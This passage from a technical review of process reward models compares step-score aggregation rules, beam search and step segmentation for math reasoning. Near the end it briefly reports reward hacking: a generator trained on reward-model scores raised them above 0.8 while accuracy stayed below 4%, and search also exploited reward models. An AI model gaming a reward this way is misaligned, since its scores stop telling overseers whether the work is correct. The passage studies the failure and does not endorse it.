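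The differences on single benchmarks can be much larger than the averages, and they are largest on MMLU STEM, the science and mathematics part of a multiple-choice benchmark. When RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B ranks the 72B generator's solutions there, accuracy is 71.7% with the last step's score and 84.6% with the product of the step scores. With the Mistral version of the PRM, it rises from 67.1% to 83.4%. Majority vote gets 84.9%, so using the product avoids most of the loss relative to majority vote but does not improve on it.

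MMLU STEM strongly affects the averages. With the 72B generator, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B has a higher average with the product only because of this benchmark. On the other six, it scores 66.8% with the last score and 66.7% with either of the other rules. Excluding MMLU STEM also raises the number of combinations for the 72B generator that beat majority vote from 3 to 13 of 33.

The last score does worse than the product on MMLU STEM in 20 of the 22 pairings of PRM and generator. One possible reason is that the final line of a multiple-choice solution may only name a letter, which gives the PRM little to judge. A similar pattern appears in Zhang and colleagues' results on three Chinese benchmarks. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and the 7B generator, the last score averages 78.3%, majority vote 79.7%, and the minimum 80.5%. The last score falls behind only on the university entrance exam questions,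 some of which are multiple-choice.

The gain also depends on the number of candidates. With the product, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats majority vote on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, by 3.2 points with 8 samples but only 0.3 with 64. Both methods improved with more samples, but majority vote improved more. Zhang and colleagues report 64-sample results only for the product, so it is unclear whether another rule would have kept more of the lead.

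### Whether value labels favor the last score

Zhang and colleagues advise using the last score for PRMs trained on value labels. They report that it clearly beat the other rules on several such PRMs, and that the trend reversed for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judging model. Their full results only partly support this. With the 7B generator, the last score did best on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd, at 65.4% against 64.3% for the product and 64.9% for the minimum, but worst on Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, at 64.1% against 64.2% and 64.5%. The type of label can't explain this difference, because the first PRM is a Qwen model trained on the public Math-Shepherd data and the second is Math-Shepherd's own PRM.

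Four PRMs in the table were trained only on value labels, giving eight pairings with the two generators. Using the last score gives the best result in only one pairing. Without MMLU STEM, it is best in five, though it leads by more than half a point in only three. The last score therefore seems to work slightly better for these PRMs on questions with open answers, but the averages obscure this because they include multiple-choice questions. For the PRM trained on human labels, the last score gives the worst result with both generators, which fits the other half of the claim.

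A second study from 2025, *SCAN* by Ding, Shi and colleagues, gives a mixed answer on open-answer problems alone. They trained two PRMs on value labels after reducing the errors in the labels. One of their corrections divides a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, so that a sound step does not get a low label because the completer is weak. SCAN-Base was trained on 101,000 samples from one completer, and SCAN-Pro on those plus 97,000 from two other models. Both started from the same Qwen model.

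Ding and colleagues selected from eight solutions generated by the same 7B model that Zhang's team used. Majority vote averaged 68.7% across their four benchmarks. SCAN-Base reached 69.1% with the minimum step score and 69.3% with the last. SCAN-Pro reached 70.1% with the minimum, a gain of 1.4 points over majority vote, but 68.9% with the last score, a gain of 0.2 points. OlympiadBench accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between the two rules. Switching to a weighted vote narrowed the gap to 0.9 points, with 70.2% for the minimum and 69.3% for the last score.

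The two papers also show that comparing rules across studies is risky. On the four benchmarks they share, EurusPRM-Stage2 with the minimum step score averages 66.3% in Zhang and colleagues' results, 2.7 points below majority vote, but 69.2% in Ding and colleagues' results, half a point above majority vote. Both papers use the same generator, number of samples and rule. Their results for the PRM trained on human labels differ by only 0.1 points, so the 2.9-point gap probably comes from how each team ran EurusPRM. The gap is larger than most differences between rules within either paper.

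For PRMs trained on a judging model's labels, Zeng and colleagues found that the minimum outperformed both the average and the last score on MMLU-Pro, and Lee and colleagues' results on the same benchmark agree. The theory predicts this for correctness labels, but MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice format could also explain it, because the last score does badly on MMLU STEM, another multiple-choice benchmark, for nearly every PRM, whatever its labels. An open-answer benchmark outside mathematics would help to separate the two explanations.

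### When the lowest score is on the final step

The minimum is often the last score, because many solutions score lowest on the final step, which usually states the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the 7B generator, the share of such solutions exceeded 40% for four PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRMs) and was much lower for the Qwen team's own two PRMs. The product also depends heavily on the final score when that score is far below the others.

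Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. They think developers have tuned PRMs to do well at best-of-N, and the PRMs have come to resemble outcome reward models. If so, a gain from ranking solutions by their lowest step score would not show that the PRM is good at finding wrong steps, even though the rule appears to depend on finding them.

For PRMs trained on value labels, there is a less worrying explanation for why the lowest score often falls on the final step. An ideal value estimate ends at 0 for every wrong solution and at 1 for every right one, so the final step of every wrong solution has the lowest score or ties for it. Ding and colleagues report that the 7B generator is right 66.7% of the time when it writes a single solution, so even an ideal value model would put the lowest score at the end in about a third of cases. A share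 somewhat above 40% is higher than that, but training on value labels accounts for much of it.

Even with this overlap, the two rules can select different candidates in best-of-N. Suppose one candidate has step scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and another has 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95. The first gets 0.70 under either rule, but the second beats it under the last-step rule and loses under the minimum. One candidate like the second is enough to change the selection. If each solution independently had a 45% chance of having its lowest score at the last step, all eight candidates would do so for fewer than 0.2% of problems.

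The share is a poor guide to how much the choice between the minimum and the last score affects accuracy. With the 7B generator, the minimum beats the last score by 3.7 and 4.1 points for the EurusPRMs, although both have shares above 40%. The minimum leads by 0.4 points for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and trails by 1.0 for Skywork-PRM-7B. For the two Qwen PRMs with low shares, the rules differ by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

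### Right answers with wrong steps

All of these accuracies depend only on the final answer. Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled solutions from the 7B generator that had the right answer and checked their steps by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share was larger for harder problems.

Most PRMs usually miss such errors. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B in 13.9% and the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%. Only the Qwen team's own two PRMs found the error in more than half, at 53.9% and 58.1%.

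Grading by final answer rewards a PRM for missing errors in solutions that still reach the right answer. Suppose majority vote gets 65 of 100 problems right. One PRM selects 70 solutions with right answers, 15 of which contain errors, and a stricter PRM selects 67, 5 of which contain errors. The first PRM's reported gain is 5 points and the second's is 2, but the first found 55 sound solutions and the second found 62. The 5-point gain is accurate as a count of final answers but overstates how well the first PRM finds correct reasoning.

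Zhang and colleagues found such a reversal when they trained PRMs on three types of labels. They measured error detection by the F1 score on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value labels | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM that was worst at finding errors had the highest best-of-8 accuracy. This evidence is suggestive at most, since the best-of-8 accuracies span only one point, about two-thirds of that gap comes from a single benchmark, and all three PRMs scored below majority vote. *SCAN* has a clearer example of how poorly best-of-N accuracy measures error detection. SCAN-Pro and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B tie at 70.1% in best-of-8, but their error-detection F1 scores are 59.1 and 73.5. Ding and colleagues attribute this to value labels,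 which are good at indicating whether a whole solution will succeed but less good at locating an error.

Grading only final answers can also bias a comparison of aggregation rules. When a solution reaches the right answer through flawed steps and the PRM gives those steps low scores, the minimum and the product both fall, but the last-step rule can still select the solution if its last step scores well. The last-step rule could therefore look worse than it does in these studies if the reasoning of the selected solutions were graded too.

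### Choosing the rule on the test set

Trying several aggregation rules on the test problems and reporting the best one overstates the gain, because its score is partly due to chance. The size of the bias depends on how often one rule chooses a correct solution where another chooses a wrong one. Zheng compared the product of the step scores with its length-corrected version on 500 competition problems. At most 67 of them could have affected the difference in accuracy, because on the rest the two rules chose the same solution or two correct ones.

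Suppose three rules are equally good, and any two of them differ on 30 of 500 problems, with one right and the other wrong. Each of the 30 is equally likely to favor either rule, so the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 problems (1.1 percentage points). The highest-scoring of the three will then score about 0.65 points above their true accuracy on average, which is almost half of the 1.4-point gain that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B shows under the product. Averaging over several large benchmarks reduces this upward bias, and trying more rules increases it.

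Aggregation rules tuned for each of the 11 PRMs on the 7B generator give almost no benefit on the 72B generator. On the 7B generator itself, choosing the best rule for each PRM raises average accuracy by 0.5 points over using the product for all of them. On the 72B generator, the same choices average 69.1%, which matches the product's average to one decimal place. The problems are the same for both generators, so luck with the test questions cannot fully explain the loss. Some of the choices evidently suited the 7B generator and not the PRM.

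Using one rule for every PRM avoids this problem but can favor some PRMs over others. Zhang and colleagues follow Lightman and colleagues in using the product for all their main results, even for PRMs trained on value labels. With this rule and the 7B generator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B leads the next-best PRMs of about its size by 2.7 points. The lead falls to 2.0 points if each PRM uses its own best rule. Ding and colleagues use the minimum throughout their main comparison, and the minimum is also the better of the two rules they tried for SCAN-Pro.

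Researchers can choose the aggregation rule before the test by using a separate set of problems. Wang and colleagues found that rules that selected well on the data used to make their PRM's labels also tended to do well on the test problems, so they suggest using that data to choose the rule. This method doesn't work for the last-step rule, because the value label of a finished solution is whether its answer is right. Selecting by the last label is therefore 100% accurate on the labelled data, regardless of how well the trained PRM's last score works on new problems.

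## Which wrong solutions beam search finds

Beam search uses step scores twice. After each step, it uses a pruning score to choose which partial solutions to continue. It then uses an aggregation rule to choose among the finished solutions or to weight them in a vote. The pruning score and the aggregation rule can differ. For example, a search could prune by the newest step score and make its final choice by the minimum step score. If pruning removes every correct solution, the aggregation rule cannot recover one.

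### Each rule as a pruning score

A search can apply any of the three rules to a partial solution, using the step scores so far. The minimum and the product can never rise as a solution grows, so an early low score lowers them permanently, whereas the last score can recover completely one step later.

Suppose a search keeps two partial solutions per round and generates two continuations of each. One partial solution is sound, with step scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80. The other has an error in its second step, with step scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.85. In the first two rounds, all other candidates score lower than these two, so both survive. In the third round, the two continuations of each solution get the same score as each other. The table shows the pruning scores, with the sound solution first.

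| After step | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.85 |

After step 3, the last-step rule keeps both continuations of the flawed solution and drops the sound one. The minimum and the product do the opposite. If the search had kept only one partial solution after step 2, every rule would have dropped the flawed one. The last-step rule penalizes an error in the round when the PRM gives a low score for it, and ignores the error in later rounds if the solution survives.

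Keeping the early score hurts when the PRM scored the step incorrectly or when a later step corrects the error. As in best-of-N, the newest score suits PRMs trained on value labels, such as Snell and colleagues' PRM, while the product suits PRMs that score each step on its own.

The product and the last score differ less when beam search prunes than in best-of-N. Continuations of the same partial solution share all their earlier scores, so the product ranks them in the same order as the last score. The two rules can differ only in how they rank continuations of different partial solutions, so they give the same ranking if only one partial solution survives each round. The minimum can produce ties between continuations of the same partial solution, because all those whose new score is above the earlier minimum keep that minimum as their pruning score.

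The product's bias against solutions with many steps is also mostly absent during pruning, because all unfinished candidates in a round have the same number of steps. The bias returns when finished solutions compete with unfinished ones. If a solution ends after two steps, its score stays fixed, while the score of each unfinished candidate is multiplied by another factor below 1 every round.

### Where beam search falls behind best-of-N

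Snell and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, to generate solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained their PRM on value labels based on 16 continuations per step. They compared best-of-N with beam search at budgets of up to 256 samples, using a beam width M of either 4 or the square root of the budget. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by last-step scores, so any difference in their results comes from beam search's pruning.

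Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, partly because the extra steps count towards the budget. Snell and colleagues also blame exploitation, since lookahead search optimizes the PRM's scores more strongly than the other methods do.

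Snell and colleagues found that the results varied with difficulty. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. They argue that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the generator seldom finds the right answer unaided, and guidance from the PRM helps it do so more often. These two effects partly cancel in the average over all problems, so beam search and best-of-N have similar overall accuracy at high budgets.

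*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with newer models. For generators with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. For generators with 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was best at every level of difficulty.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search guided by the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved significantly with larger budgets, but search guided by Math-Shepherd's PRM or the two RLHFlow PRMs still performed poorly and even fell below majority vote. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor performance to PRMs generalizing badly to text from a generator they were not trained on. Such a PRM harms beam search more than best-of-N because its errors affect every round.

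### Repetitive endings and very short solutions

Snell and colleagues report that when search exploits their PRM, some of the solutions it produces end in repetitive steps that add almost no information, and others are only one or two steps long.

They illustrate the repetition with a unit conversion problem. If 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? Beam search found a solution with these scores:

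| Part of the solution | Step scores |
|---|---|
| Three steps setting up the conversion | 0.21, 0.32, 0.31 |
| 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| Six steps of closing remarks and repetition | 0.91, 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 |
| Blank steps at the end | 0.64 each |

The closing remarks include "And we're done!" twice. The answer of 40 is correct, so the PRM's high scores after that point are reasonable estimates of success. But the remarks also score higher than useful steps, so a partial solution that has just completed a useful calculation, scored at 0.60, loses its place in the beam to one ending in a remark scored at 0.91.

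The six repetitive steps lower the last score only from 0.92 to 0.90 and leave the minimum at 0.21, but they cut the product almost in half, from 0.010 to 0.0055. The lower product would make the solution less likely to win a final choice by product, but it would not have done much to get the solution pruned earlier. This is because every unfinished candidate gains one factor per round, and a repetitive step's factor of 0.91 is higher than most steps of real reasoning receive.

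Repetition can also distort the final vote. Once a partial solution states its answer, most of its continuations end with that answer. Each continuation adds its score to the answer's total, although all of them rest on the same reasoning. The answer of 40 daps is correct, but a wrong answer that the PRM scored highly would benefit in the same way.

In another example from Snell and colleagues, the generator computes 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361 = 1600 and then restates the result several times, with scores between 0.91 and 0.95. A third example shows why it might help to discard early scores. The problem is to find the point on a line that is equally far from two given points. The PRM gives several early steps scores of only 0.01 to 0.03, even though they set up the distance formula correctly. The score then climbs to 0.39 by the end, and the answer is correct. If the solution were scored by its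 minimum step score, it could not have scored above 0.01. The search might still have kept it, because competing solutions may have scored just as low.

The very short solutions are harder to explain. Multiplying step scores favors short solutions, but Snell and colleagues used only the newest score, both to prune and to make the final choice, so multiplication can't be the only cause.

One possible cause is repeated selection. A solution has to survive one round per step, so shorter solutions face fewer rounds. If a sound partial solution has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has an 81% chance of surviving two rounds but only a 35% chance of surviving ten. A finished solution also keeps its last score, even if that score is high by luck, while the PRM scores an unfinished solution afresh after every step. This explanation is an inference, and Snell and colleagues don't test it.

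The PRM's training data may be another cause. Liu and colleagues ran the same searches with two PRMs that share a base model but were trained on solutions from different generators. The training solutions averaged 237 tokens for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B and 333 for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B. At the same budget, searches with the Deepseek PRM used nearly twice as many tokens. They suggest that each PRM gives higher scores to solutions about as long as those it was trained on.

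In one example, the generator has to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Beam search with the Mistral version produced five steps and the answer 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. The PRM scored the steps 0.42, 0.62, 0.56, 0.87 and 0.81. The third step (0.56) includes the false claim that 220 is a multiple of 30, and the fourth (0.87) multiplies 220 by 3 and wrongly concludes that the problem is solved.

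Search with the Deepseek version reached the correct answer, 2220, in eleven steps, all scored between 0.81 and 0.92. The last step again scored 0.81. If a single PRM had given both sets of scores, the two solutions would have tied under the last-step rule. The correct solution would have scored higher under the minimum (0.81 to 0.42) and, despite its six extra steps, under the product (0.24 to 0.10). The scores come from two PRMs, so this comparison only illustrates how the rules work.

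### Why a larger pool can favor wrong candidates

Dalal and colleagues turn their limit on the number of candidates, n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²), into a limit on the width of a beam. As before, Δ is the quality advantage of the single right candidate and σ is the noise in the scores. In a larger pool, the luckiest wrong candidate tends to score highest. Their beam of width k keeps k partial solutions and writes k continuations of each, so n = k². The largest width at which search should still help, rounded down to a whole number, is therefore

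k = √(1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²))

The useful width grows exponentially with the square of the gap divided by the noise:

| Quality gap divided by noise | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 54 |

A modest improvement in the PRM can therefore make a much wider search worthwhile. In the model, widening the beam without improving the PRM eventually becomes counterproductive.

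The limit is conservative for at least two reasons. For small pools, the approximation behind it, σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), overstates the largest boost that noise gives any wrong candidate. With 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average for normally distributed noise is 1.74σ. Beam search also keeps k candidates, so it loses the right one only if at least k wrong ones score higher. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their result as a lower bound on the safe width.

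The assumption of a single right candidate matters most. A larger pool usually contains more right candidates, and the highest-scoring of them also gets a bonus. If a fixed share of candidates is right and all scores have the same independent, normally distributed noise, a larger pool makes the top score more likely to belong to a right candidate, so search would never get worse. A decline must have another cause, such as right candidates that stay very rare or errors that the PRM makes repeatedly on the same kind of text.

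Dalal and colleagues tested beams of width 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some searches used Math-Shepherd's PRM, and others used perplexity, a measure of how well the generator predicts its own text. The table shows accuracy for a single sample and for width 4.

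| Generator | PRM, single sample | PRM, width 4 | Change with PRM | Change with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | +3.4 points | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |

This fits the prediction that a noisier scorer supports only a narrower beam. In one perplexity-guided search, a wrong candidate outscored the right one by only 0.009. The top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of the 2,770 selections in the same subject.

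The experiment does not test the exponential formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure the gap or the noise. They inferred from the results that the useful width was 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. Accuracy with the PRM was highest at width 4, the widest beam their budget allowed, so the decline appeared only with perplexity. The 8.9-point lead is over a single sample, which takes less compute than a beam of width 4 that considers up to 16 candidates at each step. A majority vote over several samples might have produced part of that lead.

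### Searches that drop every right path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested larger searches and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage doesn't depend on which finished solution is chosen as the answer, so any loss of coverage must happen during the search.

The experiment compared b solutions from beam search with b independent samples. Beam search wrote eight continuations of each surviving partial solution, so it generated far more text for the same number of finished solutions. With a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, beam search led by more than 20 points on GSM8K when it returned one solution, but trailed by about 5 points when it returned 32. The table shows its lead in coverage on MATH, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator.

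| MATH difficulty level | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 points | −11.6 points |
| 2 | +18.9 points | −24.4 points |
| 3 | +12.1 points | −42.5 points |
| 4 | +13.5 points | −43.8 points |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 points | −37.8 points |

The losses are larger on harder problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that beam search hurt on easy problems and helped on most harder ones. The different measures could explain much of this difference. Coverage counts a problem as solved by independent sampling if one of 32 solutions is right, even if a vote would never choose that solution. Such isolated successes are most common on hard problems. Coverage is the right measure when something else, such as a proof checker, can check the answers, but it overstates what best-of-N would achieve with a PRM.

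Yu and colleagues also examined where searches guided by a value model trained only on final answers went wrong. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several continuations reached the right answer, sampling 4 continuations on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, the search at some point had valid candidates and kept none of them. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a valid candidate. This definition of valid is generous, since one correct continuation in 16 is enough, so some of the dropped candidates were unlikely to lead to the right answer anyway.

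These failures were most frequent when valid candidates made up a small share of the pool. Dalal and colleagues assume a similar situation, with one right candidate among many wrong ones. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates at the first selection to as many as 256, more problems had a valid candidate, but the chance that the search kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

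### How the aggregation rule might change the limit

Dalal and colleagues pruned only by the last score, so applying their analysis to other aggregation rules is an inference. The formula depends on the quality gap and the noise in the pruning score, and both change with the rule.

The last score contains the noise of only one judgement, but the gap can disappear if the PRM's scores recover after an error, and then no beam is narrow enough to be safe. The product preserves the gap from a noticed error but accumulates noise from every step. If the errors in the logarithms of the scores are independent, this noise grows with the square root of the number of steps. A gap of four times the noise right after the error would shrink to twice the noise after four steps, and the useful pool would fall from 2,981 candidates to 8. This calculation overstates the problem for continuations of the same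 partial solution, because the noise from their shared steps cancels when the search compares them.

With the product, a mistakenly high score on a wrong step also keeps the solution's overall score too high in later rounds, whereas under the last-step rule the solution needs another mistakenly high score on the next step. If the minimum is used, one mistakenly low score caps a correct solution's overall score for the rest of the search. Which effect matters most depends on how often the PRM's scores recover after real errors and how noisy they are on correct steps.

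### Tests of the rule inside beam search

Liu and colleagues used two PRMs to compare rules for choosing the final answer on MATH-500. For each rule, they either took the answer with the highest solution score or used a weighted vote. The rules included averaging the step scores but not multiplying them.

| Rule and final choice | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.8% | 87.6% |
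| Minimum, highest score | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Last step, highest score | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Average, highest score | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Minimum, weighted vote | 86.6% | 87.6% |
| Last step, weighted vote | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Average, weighted vote | 86.8% | 87.6% |

With the Skywork PRM, changing the rule moves accuracy by up to 2.8 points when the highest-scoring solution is chosen, but by only 0.4 points in a weighted vote. With the Qwen PRM, changing the rule hardly affects accuracy under either method. No combination beats majority vote by more than 0.2 points. These figures cover only the choice among finished solutions, and a different pruning score could have led to a different set of solutions.

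None of the studies cited here changes the pruning score between the minimum, the product and the last step while keeping the same PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, comes closest. Its PRM estimates two probabilities at each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was valid so far, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new score is

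p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

Suppose p is 0.90 and the next step has a break probability of 0.70 and no chance of repair. The score falls to 0.27. If the following step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.80, the score rises to 0.84. Without repair, it would be 0.26. If the repair probability is zero at every step, the score is the product of the probabilities that each step introduces no error. An early error lowers later values of the full score, as it does with the product, but the full score can recover when a later step appears to fix the error.

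The study tested this score in a beam search that kept four partial solutions and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the PRMs in the table have 4 billion parameters. Gaokao is a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance exam.

| PRM | MATH-500, 4 / 8 / 12 continuations | Gaokao, 4 / 8 / 12 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 62.3 / 59.8 / 61.4% | 52.6 / 53.3 / 52.7% |
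| Final-answer labels only | 73.1 / 75.2 / 74.9% | 61.7 / 64.8 / 63.0% |
| Both kinds of labels, no break or repair | 75.4 / 75.4 / 75.6% | 62.9 / 63.2 / 61.1% |
| Both kinds of labels, break and repair | 76.0 / 78.6 / 79.8% | 63.5 / 65.8 / 67.9% |

Only the PRM with break and repair probabilities improved with every increase in the number of continuations on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, its smaller 1.7-billion-parameter version rose from 68.8% to 70.5%, then fell to 70.0%. Tripling the number of continuations brought little or no benefit for most of the other PRMs, as one would expect if larger pools also give a PRM more chances to select a bad continuation.

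The PRM trained only on human step labels did much worse in beam search than in best-of-N. With the same generator, it averaged 76.0% on MATH-500 in best-of-N with 8 to 128 samples, while beam search stayed below the 65.8% scored by a single sample. The budgets differ, but the gap of about 15 points between beam search and best-of-N is too large to dismiss. Both methods used the score of the latest step. Training on human step labels stops at the first error, so it gave the PRM little basis for scoring the steps after an error. Beam search relies on such scores in every round, whereas best-of-N relies on them only once.

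When the researchers set the repair probability to zero, average beam search accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%, while best-of-N accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.6%. This suggests that a product-like pruning score lowers accuracy by dropping solutions that could still recover. The evidence is indirect because the researchers removed repair during training as well as search, so the two versions are different PRMs.

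Training a generator on PRM scores produces related failures under two of the rules. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) raised average scores above 0.8 this way while accuracy stayed below 4%. The generator wrote elaborate but flawed solutions when the score was one PRM's last step score, and a single empty opening sentence when it was another PRM's minimum step score. The two PRMs differ in more than the rule, so the experiment can't show whether the rule determined which failure occurred.

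None of the studies cited here varies the aggregation rule and the segmentation together. In beam search, moving a step boundary changes both the scores that the rule combines and where the search drops candidates, so results for one segmentation may not hold for another.

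## Where steps are cut: line breaks, model confidence and learned chunks

A system can set step boundaries using the layout of the text, the generator's token probabilities, or a model trained to mark them.

### Line breaks

Cutting at line breaks needs no extra model and works on any text. According to *PDCR* (2026), the most common heuristic starts a new step at each newline or after sentence-ending punctuation, but *TRACES* finds that cutting at the blank lines between paragraphs seems to be the most widely adopted method.

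The two rules can produce very different steps. Steps in PRM800K end at newlines, and a line often holds a single claim. For example, one algebra solution calls the numerator x on its first line and gives the denominator as 3x − 7 on its second. Zhang and colleagues split at blank lines, so one of their steps can hold several such claims.

Lightman and colleagues had to teach their generator to write this way. They prompted a model with a few examples, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the generator on them for one pass through the data, intending to teach it the format but no new mathematics. Snell and colleagues got the same format from PaLM 2 without training, by putting four correct solutions from PRM800K in the prompt. They then cut its output at each newline, both to train their PRM and to search with it.

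A PRM can fail to transfer to another model's solutions even when the steps are laid out the same way. Before training their own PRM, Snell and colleagues tried one trained on PRM800K and found that even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspect this happened because PRM800K is made up of GPT-4's solutions, which differ from PaLM 2's.

In all of these systems the designer chooses the rule for cutting steps, but the generator writes the line breaks, so samples for one problem can contain the same argument in different numbers of steps. Search therefore selects among layouts as well as arguments. *ExpRL* (2026) cuts at the "###" headings that its generator writes by default. About 98.3% of the generator's solutions contain at least one heading, and each of the others is treated as a single step. Training can also change how many headings the generator writes.

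Blank lines match changes in the reasoning fairly well. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted the paragraphs of long reasoning texts by the kind of thinking they contain. About 82% contained one kind, 16% two, and 2% more than two. In a sample of 100 texts, cutting at sentences instead of blank lines raised the share of segments with one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the average number of segments from 111.7 to 182.3.

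Blank lines can also cause the opposite problem, splitting one thought into several steps. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small Qwen model puts blank lines around its equations, so the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" become a complete step with nothing to check. In most open models that reason at length before answering, blank lines produce more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Even if a PRM scored each of 150 steps at 0.99, the product of the scores would be 0.22.

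Some researchers therefore ask the generator for larger steps. *GenPRM* (2025) says that newline cuts may be too fine and starts each solution with "Step 1:", which prompts the generator to number its steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) prompts the generator to number its steps and mark them with tags.

### Cutting at low-confidence tokens

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, argue that line breaks rarely mark the points where a solution could go either way. Their method places the cuts with the generator's own probabilities:

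1. Sample 30 solutions to each training problem, remove duplicates, and record the probability that the generator gave each token it chose.
2. Set a threshold so that about 2% of all tokens fall below it.
3. End a step at each token below the threshold, and at the end of the solution.
4. Give each step a hard value label based on eight continuations.
5. Train the PRM to predict these labels.

If the generator gives the token "22" a low probability when it writes "28 − 5 = 22" in the notebook problem, the step ends right after the wrong result, even if the sentence continues. Value labels work well with such cuts because a model can write continuations from any point in a text. Correctness labels are harder to assign because a person can't say whether half a sentence is right.

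Liu, Lu and colleagues took the 2% figure from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they cite for the share of human thinking that is deliberate. They did not choose it by comparing thresholds.

The analysis covered 1.5 million cuts in 78 million tokens from a Mistral model trained on mathematics. Mathematical expressions accounted for 21.03% of the cuts but only 3.85% of the tokens, so about one in nine tokens in these expressions ended a step. Conjunctions accounted for another 29.00% of the cuts, and newlines for only 2.70%.

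That last figure makes line breaks and low-confidence points look more different than they are. Newlines made up only 3.85% of the tokens, so the generator was uncertain at a newline about 0.7 times as often as at an average token. In solutions from a Llama model, newlines made up 2.47% of the tokens and 6.69% of the cuts, so cuts fell at newlines about 2.7 times as often as at an average token. Whether a line break is a low-confidence point therefore depends on the generator.

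### Testing where a PRM gives its scores

To test how much the scoring position matters, Liu, Lu and colleagues changed only where already trained PRMs scored each solution. They chose among 64 candidate solutions by each one's minimum score. They tested two of their own PRMs, ASPRM-L (built on Llama) and ASPRM-M (built on Mistral), and two public PRMs that normally score at line breaks, Math-Shepherd's PRM and ER-PRM.

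| PRM | Base model | Usual scoring points | Accuracy at usual points | Accuracy at five random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L | Llama | low-confidence tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| ASPRM-M | Mistral | low-confidence tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral | line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| ER-PRM | Llama | line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

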